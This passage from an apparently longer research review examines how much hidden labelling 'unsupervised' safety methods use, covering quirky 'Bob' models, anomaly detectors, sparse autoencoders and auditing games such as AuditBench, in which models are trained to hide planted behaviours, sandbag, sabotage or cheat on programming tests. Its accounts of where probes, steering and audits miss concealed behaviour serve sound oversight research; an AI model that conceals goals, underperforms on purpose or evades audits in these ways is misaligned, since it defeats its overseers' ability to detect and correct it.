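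Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, had little or no correlation with difficulty for models in most of the datasets. Kordi and colleagues therefore think that earlier studies mixed easy and hard questions and overestimated transfer. But for a developer who can't label hard examples, the human measure is the relevant one, because it determines which examples people can label. The two studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, while Kordi and colleagues used models already tuned to follow instructions, which have less to gain from being shown the task. Some of Kordi and colleagues' bins were also small, with about 130 questions for GSM8K. But small bins can't explain why neighbouring bins did better than distant ones, so the effect of the difficulty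 gap looks real.

How much training on easy problems helps with harder ones seems to depend on the training method. On planning problems, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that easy training instances helped with harder ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which is the method Kordi and colleagues used. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's results on hard tasks there by 60.1 points. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model trained only on the three easiest levels of a five-level mathematics benchmark got 29.0% of the fourth level right, compared with 24.9% when it was trained on all five.

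These gains came on hard tasks of the same kind as the easy ones, and the mathematics model could already solve some of the harder problems. *POPE* (2026), which studies problems that a model rarely solves, found no meaningful transfer. Adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up learning at first, but performance levelled off lower than with the hard problems alone. This fits the idea that easy examples mostly help a model use skills it already has. If so, whether they help with work beyond human ability depends on whether the model already has the skill, which we can't determine from easy examples.

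There is also no general rule about which difficulties to train on. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models on a teacher model's feedback and found that very easy or very hard math problems alone generally gave worse results than a mixture. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), training on the hardest examples helped a lot with easier ones in Sudoku, but much less in math word problems and programming.

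If transfer varies this much between tasks, someone has to find out which easy task carries over to the hard one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that checking this requires better ways to evaluate performance on the hard task, and the reason for training on easy tasks was that such evaluation is difficult. Researchers can study transfer on benchmarks because somebody has already answered the hard questions. Choosing an easy training set by how well it transfers there uses those answers as supervision. Canavan and colleagues made a small comparison of this type when they tried adding other easy datasets to the number statements and measured the effect on the altered GSM8K problems. They saw little difference and used only the number statements. The comparison barely affected their results, but a developer without the GSM8K answers could not have made it.

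## Searching for failures that nobody has described

Someone who trains a probe for truth or writes a principle about harm has already decided what to look for. Developers also worry about kinds of bad behaviour they have no examples of. Anomaly detection, sparse autoencoders and blind audits could each, in principle, find these. Anomaly detection flags activations unlike those in a set that people trust. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features without labels, and people or language models then name the features. In a blind audit, people or AI agents search a model for a problem that somebody else planted.

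To test any of these methods, however, researchers need a failure they already know about, because otherwise they couldn't score the result.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues built a set of "quirky" models for studying cases in which a model represents the right answer internally but gives another. They made 96 of them by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 datasets. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, the model with "Bob" in its prompt accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, so it would label 22 + 59 = 91 true and 22 + 59 = 81 false. In another dataset, the "Bob" prompt makes it label any city east of Greenwich as being in the northern hemisphere.

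The hardest test trained the probes on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of a dataset and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. A probe that followed the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes, but the best probe, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.79 for the right answers. Probes trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 and probes trained on right answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe closed about 75% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues report that it closed 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

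CCS and PCA each closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% respectively when trained on all the examples, even though Alice's labels still set the sign. An unsupervised method should benefit from training on all the examples, because it can use the hard questions that nobody can label.

The transfer results depend slightly on knowledge of Bob. The researchers took each probe from the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. They chose this rule because they and others before them had seen that later layers sometimes follow the model's output. A developer with no Bob to test on would have to trust the rule without checking it.

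### Who decided what was normal

The anomaly detector uses the same models but doesn't try to recover the right answer. It only flags cases where the model's output may be untrustworthy. For each question, a program lists the probe scores from every layer. It then calculates how far this list, x, lies from the lists for a reference set:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average list in the reference set, and Σ describes how much the scores vary and how closely they vary together. As an invented example, suppose there are only two layers, the middle and the last. On the reference questions, each layer's scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the correlation between the layers is 0.9. A question that scores +3 in both layers has a distance of 1.0. One that scores +3 in the middle layer and −3 in the last has a distance of 4.5, although neither score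 is unusual alone. One would expect this pattern from a model that represents a statement as true and then labels it false.

In the final version of the paper, the best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Detectors built on CCS probes averaged 0.90. The scores were close to 1 on most datasets, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 on three where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

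The two groups of questions also differ in the name, so a detector could have done well by reacting to the word "Bob". The name was also present in the three weak datasets, which is evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. But the scores on those datasets were still well above 0.5, so the name may have contributed.

Mallen and colleagues say that the detector works "without access to any labeled examples". It had no examples of Bob's mistakes, which is the important part of the claim. But people could label Alice's easy questions as normal only because they knew the model answered them correctly. Most versions of the detector also use the outputs of probes trained on labels for those same questions.

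A developer would also need a threshold, which the researchers never set. If honest answers to hard questions look unusual compared with honest answers to easy ones, a threshold based on the easy questions would cause many false alarms. The researchers mention this difficulty in a footnote.

Bob is also a convenient failure because he never appears in the reference set. If a model sometimes misbehaves on ordinary requests, any reference set collected from those requests will probably include some of the misbehaviour. The detector will then treat it as normal unless a developer recognises it and removes it first.

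### Features found without labels and chosen with them

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a trusted reference set. It is a small network that turns a model's activations x into a longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. One version minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The penalty favours features that each stand for one thing, such as the Byzantine Empire or a word that rhymes with "it". No labels enter this training.

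Labels enter when somebody wants to use the features. There are too many for a person to interpret one by one, so a program typically shows a language model some texts on which a feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and asks what the first group has in common. The researcher must then decide which features matter. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a news headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between labelled positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on them.

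These probes had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones trained directly on the activations, even when labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' own account, reports that the autoencoder probes at first seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers compared the best test scores. When they used separate validation data to choose between methods, they could not reliably pick the better one.

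A second comparison from 2025, by Wu and colleagues, covered 500 concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and just asking a language model, detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a given concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

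Peng and colleagues think the comparisons tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. The rebuilt activations can't contain more information than the originals, so a labelled probe on the originals should usually win when somebody can name the concept in advance. But a sparse autoencoder can list concepts that nobody thought of, which a probe can't do. They cite work that found which features of news headlines predict how much attention they get, and other work that found surprising preferences in human ratings of chatbot answers, such as a high win rate for toxic replies. A mistaken feature also does less harm in this kind of search, because a researcher can label the data for the suggested concept afterwards and check whether it predicts the outcome.

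This is a good case for using sparse autoencoders to suggest hypotheses, but the search still needs an outcome to predict, such as the reader engagement and human ratings in the examples above. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Someone looking for an unknown failure can't name it beforehand and also has no record of which of the model's outputs were failures, so they have to read through thousands of features and decide which look worrying.

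An image experiment in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (June 2026) has the same limitation. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on photographs that included no tench, a kind of fish, and the paper suggests from the results that autoencoders may be able to detect concepts absent from their training. But the researchers put the tench pictures back when they selected which features to test, so the selection relied on labelled examples of the missing concept.

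The most practical argument for sparse autoencoders may be convenience. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped that only the autoencoder would reveal misleading patterns and faulty labels in their datasets. They later found the same problems using ordinary probes, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that the autoencoder made the work much easier because tools for browsing its features already existed.

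### Audits of models with a planted problem

An audit tests the whole search, including the step from a suspicious feature to a correct description of the problem. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong, and three succeeded.

AI agents have since played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its activations found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success. A company auditing its own model can also search that data, but this helps most when the problem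 has left a visible trace there. The researchers warn that the result may not be representative because they had also used this game to develop the agent.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models instead of one. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and each was trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model and submits up to ten guesses. It succeeds if another model judges that at least one guess describes the planted behaviour.

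| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Finishing an answer that starts with given words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9 |
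| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tools worked without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. On a model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because the features pointed to AI governance. With three other tools, the agent found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 runs. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced a feature about the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what it meant and asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead.

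Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. The steering vector came from a single pair of responses, one honest and one deceptive. It evidently led the models to talk about misalignment in general more readily than about their particular fault.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Developers don't know which type a real failure would resemble. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds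 that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will help with ones that arise naturally.

### What the auditors already knew

The agents in *AuditBench* didn't know which behaviour they were looking for, but their instructions contained several hints. They were told that researchers had planted one specific behaviour in the model, and were reminded of this during the search. The prompt also listed things to ignore, such as ordinary refusals, garbled text and responses to standard jailbreaks. The helper model also received a description of the kind of problem, which "isn't harmful/toxic" but relates to more general worries about AI safety.

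A developer testing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, which makes it hard to decide when to stop and how seriously to take a weak clue. All 56 models in the benchmark had something wrong with them, so it can't measure how often an agent would report a problem in a model that has none. Agents also had an incentive to submit doubtful candidates, because they were allowed ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones.

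Known failures also shaped the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 of the models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours, and used these models to choose the steering strength and decide which autoencoder features to filter out. They say this iteration was necessary because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agents.

The results for Petri show how much a starting list can steer a search. Petri expands written scenarios into conversations, and its default scenarios mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. In 41 of 64 runs, agents given Petri's summaries identified models that defer to users' mistakes, compared with 17 runs without the summaries. But they identified models with excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. Agents that read the summaries asked the model far fewer questions of their own, and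 half tested ideas taken from Petri.

The auditor in another game knew what kind of problem to look for. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an Anthropic researcher five models and asked which of them sabotaged the company's work. Three were saboteurs that had not been trained to hide it, and two were harmless. The researcher had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent, and classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

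The agent's summary report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but this was lost in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other erratic behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. One useful score measured how bizarre the model's behaviour was, which is about as close as an audit has come to searching for failures without a description of them. A person still had to read the bizarre transcripts and recognise the sabotage.

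Auditors sometimes find behaviors that nobody planted. An agent that Anthropic built to hold hundreds of probing conversations found that Claude Opus 4 very often begins to express spiritual bliss after talking to another copy of itself for long enough. This is good evidence that a broad search can find unexpected behavior, but this behavior was easy to notice, and there was no reason to expect the model to hide it.

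### Why success on known failures may not carry over

Researchers may choose prompts, settings and thresholds that work on the failures they already have examples of. A method can then score very well on those failures and still miss one that looks different in the activations.

Suppose that activations have two dimensions, that normal texts cluster around (0, 0), and that known failures move the activations by 3 along the first dimension. A developer trains a probe that reads only the first dimension and sets the alarm threshold at 2.

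| Text | Position | Probe score | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| New failure | (0.5, 3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Harmless text on a new topic | (0, 3) | 0 | 3.0 |

The probe misses the new failure. Testing it on a thousand more known failures wouldn't reveal the problem, because known failures all lie along the first dimension. An alarm based on distance catches the new failure but also goes off for the harmless text. To separate the two, somebody has to judge which one is bad, and that judgement is a label.

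The anomaly detector for quirky models also measures distance only in the probes' scores. It therefore misses any failure that leaves those scores unchanged, however much the rest of the activations change.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found both kinds of error in a more realistic setting. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and could add harmless oddities to any of them. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models. Its deception probes correctly raised suspicion about one of them, but also reacted to harmless oddities in other models. After the first phase, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and flagging all three harmless ones.

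This result shows that a team with 160 hours of work and a named type of failure to look for couldn't reliably tell a real problem from a harmless quirk. The methods weren't necessarily worse than guessing, because coin tosses would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time.

### Whether a broad concept covers unseen cases

This argument is weaker if many failures share a feature, because a developer then doesn't need an example of each one. Models that hide a goal, invent a citation or pretend to be incompetent may all represent what they are doing as dishonest. If so, a new failure in the toy example would also move the activations along the first dimension, and a probe trained on simple lies would catch it.

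Three results support this reply. In the quirky model experiments, no probe's training data included Bob's mistakes, yet most of the probes tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, on questions harder than those they were trained on. Apollo's deception probe was trained on simple instructed lies and could detect concealed insider trading. Training a model on ethical advice reduced blackmail in scenarios unlike the training data.

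The quirky models support this only for some kinds of new case. For each dataset, the researchers trained and tested the probe on the same kind of question. The test examples used a different name and were harder, but they didn't show whether a probe trained on wrong sums would also work on, say, hidden loyalties. For some methods, success also depended on the form of the questions. With ten or more prompt styles mixed together, CCS and PCA closed almost none of the gap on one model, while logistic regression on contrast pairs still closed 83%.

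The evidence against a single, broad feature for dishonesty comes from tests that changed the kind of lie. With its old threshold, Apollo's probe fell close to chance on models trained to lie. In *AuditBench*, a vector meant to make models more honest made the planted behaviours harder to find. That result is weaker evidence, because an agent had to interpret the steered answers, and a better agent might have ignored the false confessions in them.

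Many failures may not involve dishonesty. A model that grows steadily more excitable during a conversation, one of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, needn't deceive anyone. The same could be true of a model that believes a harmful action is right. A developer could add probes for harm, manipulation or unusual enthusiasm, but somebody first has to think of each failure and describe it.

The reply is therefore strongest when the failure is a new example of a kind people can already name. Dishonesty is a good concept to start with, because a model that is hiding something usually has to mislead somebody. For other failures, a good score on known lies gives a developer little reason for confidence.

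### Tests that withhold the answer from the auditors

Researchers can partly test whether a method finds failures nobody has described by withholding whole types of failure. If they split examples at random, invented citations, for instance, may appear in both the training and test sets, and a method can succeed by learning what they look like. A stricter test withholds every example of that type from the people writing the prompts, training the method and choosing its settings. *AuditBench* already allows such a test. The development of its tools involved six behaviours, which occur in 24 of its 56 models. Researchers could report results for the other 32 models, whose behaviours played no part in that development, separately from the overall averages.

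It also helps if a separate team plants the failures. Otherwise, the person who builds a detector might unintentionally plant a failure that it can find. Taylor and colleagues kept the two teams apart, with a referee to enforce the rules, and required some of the models to be harmless. They also limited the time for each phase to imitate the pressure of a real testing exercise. Several other techniques looked promising after the game, when the answers were known, but the researchers warn that this isn't strong evidence that the detection team could have won with them.

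Thresholds should also be fixed before testing. Taylor and colleagues decided before the game what would count as a win. The auditors had to give every underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming, give every harmless one at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee found clear enough. The equivalent for an anomaly detector would be to set the alarm threshold on trusted examples, keep it fixed, and then count both the missed failures and the false alarms on honest answers to hard questions.

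Blind tests with people take a lot of work because an auditor who has learned the answer can't play the same game again. AI agents can repeat a game from the same starting point, but their developers remember the answer and may adjust the agents to it. Anthropic warned about its own result for this reason. A separate team would have to keep planting new failures.

A method could score perfectly on a careful test and still miss many kinds of failure. Suppose it caught all eight of the behaviours that played no part in developing the tools in *AuditBench*. If future failures came from the same pool as those eight, the method could miss up to 31% of the types in that pool, at 95% confidence. Future failures might also come from outside that pool, because somebody had to think of each of the eight behaviours before planting it.

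## How to measure and report the supervision a method uses

Separate teams and thresholds fixed in advance keep the correct answers from the people testing a method. Most of the methods described so far had no such separation, so readers have to work out how much supervision each one used. They can count the information the labels provided, or remove the supervision and measure how much worse the method performs. These two approaches often give very different results.

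### Counting the help in bits

A bit is the information in one fair coin toss. When a researcher uses labels to pick the best of k options, the choice has only k possible outcomes, so it reveals at most log₂(k) bits about the labels.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that before anyone sees the labels, each one is as uncertain as a coin toss.

| Help from the labels | What it narrows down | Bits |
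|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sign | One of 2 readings | 1 |
| Choosing the best of 32 layers | One of 32 layers | at most 5 |
| Knowing that exactly 500 answers are "yes" | About one in 40 possible answer keys | 5.3 |
| Having all the labels | One of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys | 1,000 |

About 1/√(500π), or 2.5%, of all possible answer keys have exactly 500 "yes" answers, so knowing the balance provides ½·log₂(500π) ≈ 5.3 bits. The sign, the layer and the balance together provide about 11 bits, roughly 1% of the information in the full answer key.

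The count has to include every option the researcher would have considered, even if only one appears in the paper. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) give the example of an analyst who looks at some averages before deciding which of three weight changes to study. The analyst reports one result, but the data could have led to any of the three. A researcher who checks a score, rewrites the prompt and checks again has no fixed list of options, so it is easier to count the scores. One accuracy figure on the 1,000 questions carries about 6 bits, so twenty checks could give the researcher up to about 120 bits.

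Russo and Zou proved that this information limits how much a chosen result overstates the truth:

average overstatement ≤ σ·√(2 × information)

Here σ measures how much a single result varies by chance, and information is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For accuracy on 1,000 questions, σ is at most 0.016. Choosing the sign can inflate the reported accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points on average, and choosing among 32 layers by at most 4.2. With 100 questions, these limits rise to 5.9 and 13.2.

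If the researcher chooses the layer on one labelled dataset and reports accuracy on another, the reported accuracy is no longer inflated. But the method still isn't unsupervised, because the researcher used labels to choose the layer, and a user without labels could not have chosen it this way.

### Taking the help away

One bit sets the sign of a CCS probe. Reversing the sign flips every answer, so the average probe is 71% accurate with one sign and 29% accurate with the other. Almost none of this 42-point difference is inflation, because the probe is right 71% of the time once somebody knows which group is true.

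Help that provides many bits can also make little difference. For six answers to one TruthfulQA question, the golden-label rule in internal coherence maximization provided five of the six bits needed to label them, yet accuracy fell only moderately when all consistency rules were removed. The bit count measures how many possible answer keys the help excludes, while removing the help measures how much the method depended on it, so a paper that reported only the count would make the sign look trivial.

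The effect of removing one kind of help depends on what replaces it. The probe's accuracy averages 50% if a coin toss replaces the labels that set the sign, but it can stay at 71% if one easy question replaces them. Two kinds of help can also substitute for each other. A researcher who has both an easy question and the test labels can remove either one without lowering accuracy, and would wrongly conclude that neither matters. It is therefore worth removing each kind of help separately and then all of them together.

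The average loss can hide a lot of variation. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using five labelled examples, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time for most of their models. About 27% of the time, accuracy dropped by around 13%. They also argue that researchers who tune a few-shot method on extra labels should compare it with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of labels.

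Nobody can remove the labelled data from a finished model. The closest substitute is to run the method on a base model as well, though the base model's pretraining text may contain the benchmark too.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The coin-toss assumption fails for the cases that matter most to safety. Suppose 1% of an AI agent's actions are malicious and a developer has records of 50,000 actions. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten malicious ones. A balanced set of 1,000 needs 500, which is every malicious action in the records, so somebody must have identified all of them before the "unsupervised" method starts.

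Knowing the balance provided only 5.3 bits in the table above, but identifying the 500 malicious actions among 50,000 here takes about 4,000 bits. The labels are also no longer equally informative. Learning that an action is malicious provides log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, while learning that one is safe provides about 0.014 bits, because 99% of the actions are safe.

The method sees only the mixed set, not these labels. But building the balanced set requires identified attacks, and a developer who has 500 of them could train an ordinary supervised probe on them. If nobody has seen the failure before, the developer doesn't know the 1% either and so can't use the formula.

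### Tests that a paper can report

Some removal tests take little enough work that almost any paper could include them. One is to put random labels in the prompt, which closed more than half of the gap to golden labels on several benchmarks. For probes, the equivalent is to test untrained random directions. The sign of each direction should be chosen the same way as the real probe's, since otherwise the comparison unfairly favors the real probe.

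Methods built on contrast pairs also need a shuffling test, in which the researcher reverses the order of the two texts in a random half of the pairs. A difference of means will usually shrink to near zero, as in the example with honesty and tone. CCS would also do worse if its "Yes" and "No" texts were mixed up, but anyone can put those in order without knowing which is true. If the test shows that the order matters, the researcher still has to check whether people needed the answers to set it.

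The training data should have the same class balance as the data a user would have, even if only ten actions in a thousand are malicious. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that a method tried only on balanced data may not be "truly unsupervised". The test set can still contain extra malicious actions, because a score based on only ten would be very noisy. The test labels are not a problem as long as nobody uses the score to change the method.

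Researchers should also fix the settings before they see any labels, and report every prompt and seed. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) examined image models meant to learn, without labels, a separate number for each property of a picture, such as an object's colour or size. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and finding good settings seemed to require labels. If a paper reports only the best run of such a method, readers can't tell whether the result comes from the method or from the choice of run.

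### More labels for tuning than for training

Semi-supervised learning had this problem before language models did. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes it in research using SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Many researchers trained models on only 1,000 labels to imitate a shortage, but tuned them on a validation set with about 7,000 more, which anyone facing a real shortage would have used for training.

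A realistic validation set would be too small to do the job. To be 95% sure that a measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one, a standard bound asks for

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 examples

Oliver and colleagues pointed out that the methods they compared often differed by about a point or less. In a direct test with a validation set a tenth the size of the training set, they couldn't tell the methods apart, even when they compared them on the same examples, which should cancel some of the noise.

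They then tuned the baseline, which used no unlabelled data, as much as the semi-supervised methods, with 1,000 trials each. An earlier paper had reported that one method cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 34.85% to 12.36%. In their own test, the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%, which suggests that much of the original gain came from a weak baseline. A model first trained on a different labelled dataset, ImageNet, had an error of 12.09%, lower than every semi-supervised method they tried, so the ImageNet labels helped more than the unlabelled pictures did.

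Seven years later, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, still described tuning in this field as ambiguous and unstandardized. They treated tuning on held-out labels as data leakage, so they ranked the settings on seven measures that need no labels and chose the one with the best average rank. Under this procedure, training on only the few labelled images often matched methods that also used the unlabelled ones.

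### Choosing a model without labels

If label-free measures could reliably pick the best model, much of the supervision hidden in the choice of settings would be unnecessary. Anomaly detection is an obvious place to test this, because anomalies are rare and labels for them are scarce. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven label-free strategies for choosing among 297 detectors on 39 tasks. The chosen detectors performed only about as well as a state-of-the-art detector with random settings. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) also finds that such strategies "provide limited benefit", and *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) calls the problem open.

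According to *DQS* (2025), many publications on unsupervised anomaly detection use labelled data to set the alarm threshold, which technically makes their methods supervised. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that use label information implicitly.

Research that aims to remove labels can still rely on them. In *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, Idan (2024) replaces the labelled validation set with the consensus of a varied group of detectors, which should agree about the strongest anomalies and disagree about the exact order of ordinary cases. On ten datasets, this reportedly evaluated models about as well as labels did. But the first definition of an ordinary case gave unsatisfactory results on some datasets, so Idan changed it, and chose cut-offs that worked best in the experiments. Judging the first results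 unsatisfactory presumably required the benchmark labels. The cut-offs also depend on the share of anomalies in the data, which a user would have to know or guess. The method can still be useful, and a user could now apply the final version unchanged, but the results on the ten datasets are weaker evidence than they would be if Idan had fixed the definition first.

Some results are more hopeful. *AUCp* (2026) describes a label-free score for choosing which saved version of an anomaly detector to use, and reports that it was more reliable than the usual reconstruction error on seven datasets. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) avoids the choice by pretraining one detector on artificial data, so users don't have to tune it for each new dataset. People still have to use their judgement when they design the artificial data.

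*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares ways to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a language model saved during training. One rule picked the checkpoint with the most right answers on labelled validation questions. Another, which needs no labels, picked the checkpoint that most often agreed with the most common answer across all checkpoints. Across 60 training runs in mathematics, the rule with labels gained 0.01 points over keeping the last checkpoint, and the agreement rule gained 0.15. Neither gain was distinguishable from zero. A third rule, based on how probable the model found the reference solutions, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. Using labels to choose a setting doesn't always help, so every comparison should include a default that requires no selection.

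Chang and colleagues also set a good example by fixing choices in advance. In a second experiment, on common-sense questions, they fixed the procedure before training 12 new models and the choice of checkpoints before looking at the test results. The gains over the last checkpoint were again too small to distinguish from zero.

Label-free methods can also rank whole models. In *CoEval* (2026), a pool of language models writes questions, answers them and grades the answers, and each judge gets more weight the more it agrees with the rest. Its ranking of thirteen models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, warn that if an evaluation combines its judges in the wrong way, more data can make it "more confidently wrong". They also estimate each judge's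 reliability without labels. Agreement can identify a judge that differs from the others, but not a mistake that most of them share.

In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write semi-supervised learning programs for six image datasets, each with two amounts of labelled data. The best program that the agents wrote beat the best human-designed method in 8 of the 12 settings, by up to 21.8 points. To find the best program, however, the researchers used the test labels. They then measured how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing without them:

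| Programs | How the user chooses | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Written by agents | A few held-out labels | 47.3 |
| Designed by people | Label-free measures | 42.7 |
| Written by agents | Label-free measures | 24.1 |

The three largest losses all came on pictures of eye disease, while on some other datasets the user lost almost nothing. The worst loss came from choosing *with* labels, because a handful of labels gives a very noisy score. Measured in bits, this help looks tiny, since even a choice among all 16,977 programs in the benchmark that Lin and colleagues released would take at most about 14 bits.

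Lin and colleagues also asked whether a developer with few labels should use them to train programs or to choose among them. On the eye pictures, using half of the labels to choose a program raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points, compared with training on all of them and choosing without labels. On four of the other five datasets it lowered accuracy, in one case by 29 points. A developer would need to know beforehand whether the label-free measures work on the dataset, and finding that out takes labels. They expect the problem to grow, because agents that write more programs can widen the gap between the best program and the one a user would pick.

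### A disclosure checklist

The supervision a method uses can be measured only if the paper reports it. Lao proposes a checklist for reporting it in computer vision, based partly on a manual review of 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title. The review found a growing reliance on pretrained models, with a few families, such as DINO and CLIP, accounting for a large share of that reliance. Several papers can therefore seem to discover the same ability independently when they all got it from one source. The share of CVPR papers with "unsupervised" in the title fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025. Lao suggests a possible reason, which is that methods with weaker assumptions look bad next to methods that are also called unsupervised but start from a large pretrained model, though the counts can't establish the cause.

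Lao's six items cover pretraining, its data, whether the pretrained parts stay fixed, how people selected the images, which changes to an image the method treats as irrelevant, and whether anyone tuned on the evaluation data. Most of them also apply to language models. The table arranges them by where supervision enters a method and adds the forms of help described in earlier sections.

| Entry point | Items for vision | What to state for a language model |
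|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretraining, its data, fixed or tuned parts | Base or post-trained model, labelled data known to be in its training, possible overlap with the benchmark |
| Data | Sources, filtering, typical framing | Balance of answers and how anyone knows it, known examples of the target behaviour |
| Prompts and rules | Changes treated as irrelevant, such as flipping an image | Every wording tried, any rule or ordering that depends on right answers |
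| Selection of settings | Tuning on evaluation data | Number of signs, layers, seeds, thresholds and stopping points tried, and the labels used to choose |
| Evaluation | None | When anyone first saw the labels, results for all prompts and seeds, loss when each kind of help is removed |

The last row matters most, because disclosure alone doesn't show how much the supervision contributed. On a form, "we chose the sign on the test set" and "we chose the layer on the test set" look equally serious. Lao accepts that measurements could eventually complement the checklist. Nobody has yet shown that filling in a checklist changes how researchers work, but a completed one would take up only a few lines of an appendix.

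### If every choice is supervision

A sceptic who takes the broad view of supervision can object that the list never ends, since people even design the sensors that collect the data. Lao replies that if assumptions are unavoidable, researchers have all the more reason to state them.

That is a good reason to disclose, but a form that listed every human choice would be too long to read. It makes more sense to list help that a user couldn't supply on the intended task, and any other help whose removal noticeably changes the result. The question "Is this statement true?" would then take one line, as a task specification, while five hundred identified attacks would need a full explanation.

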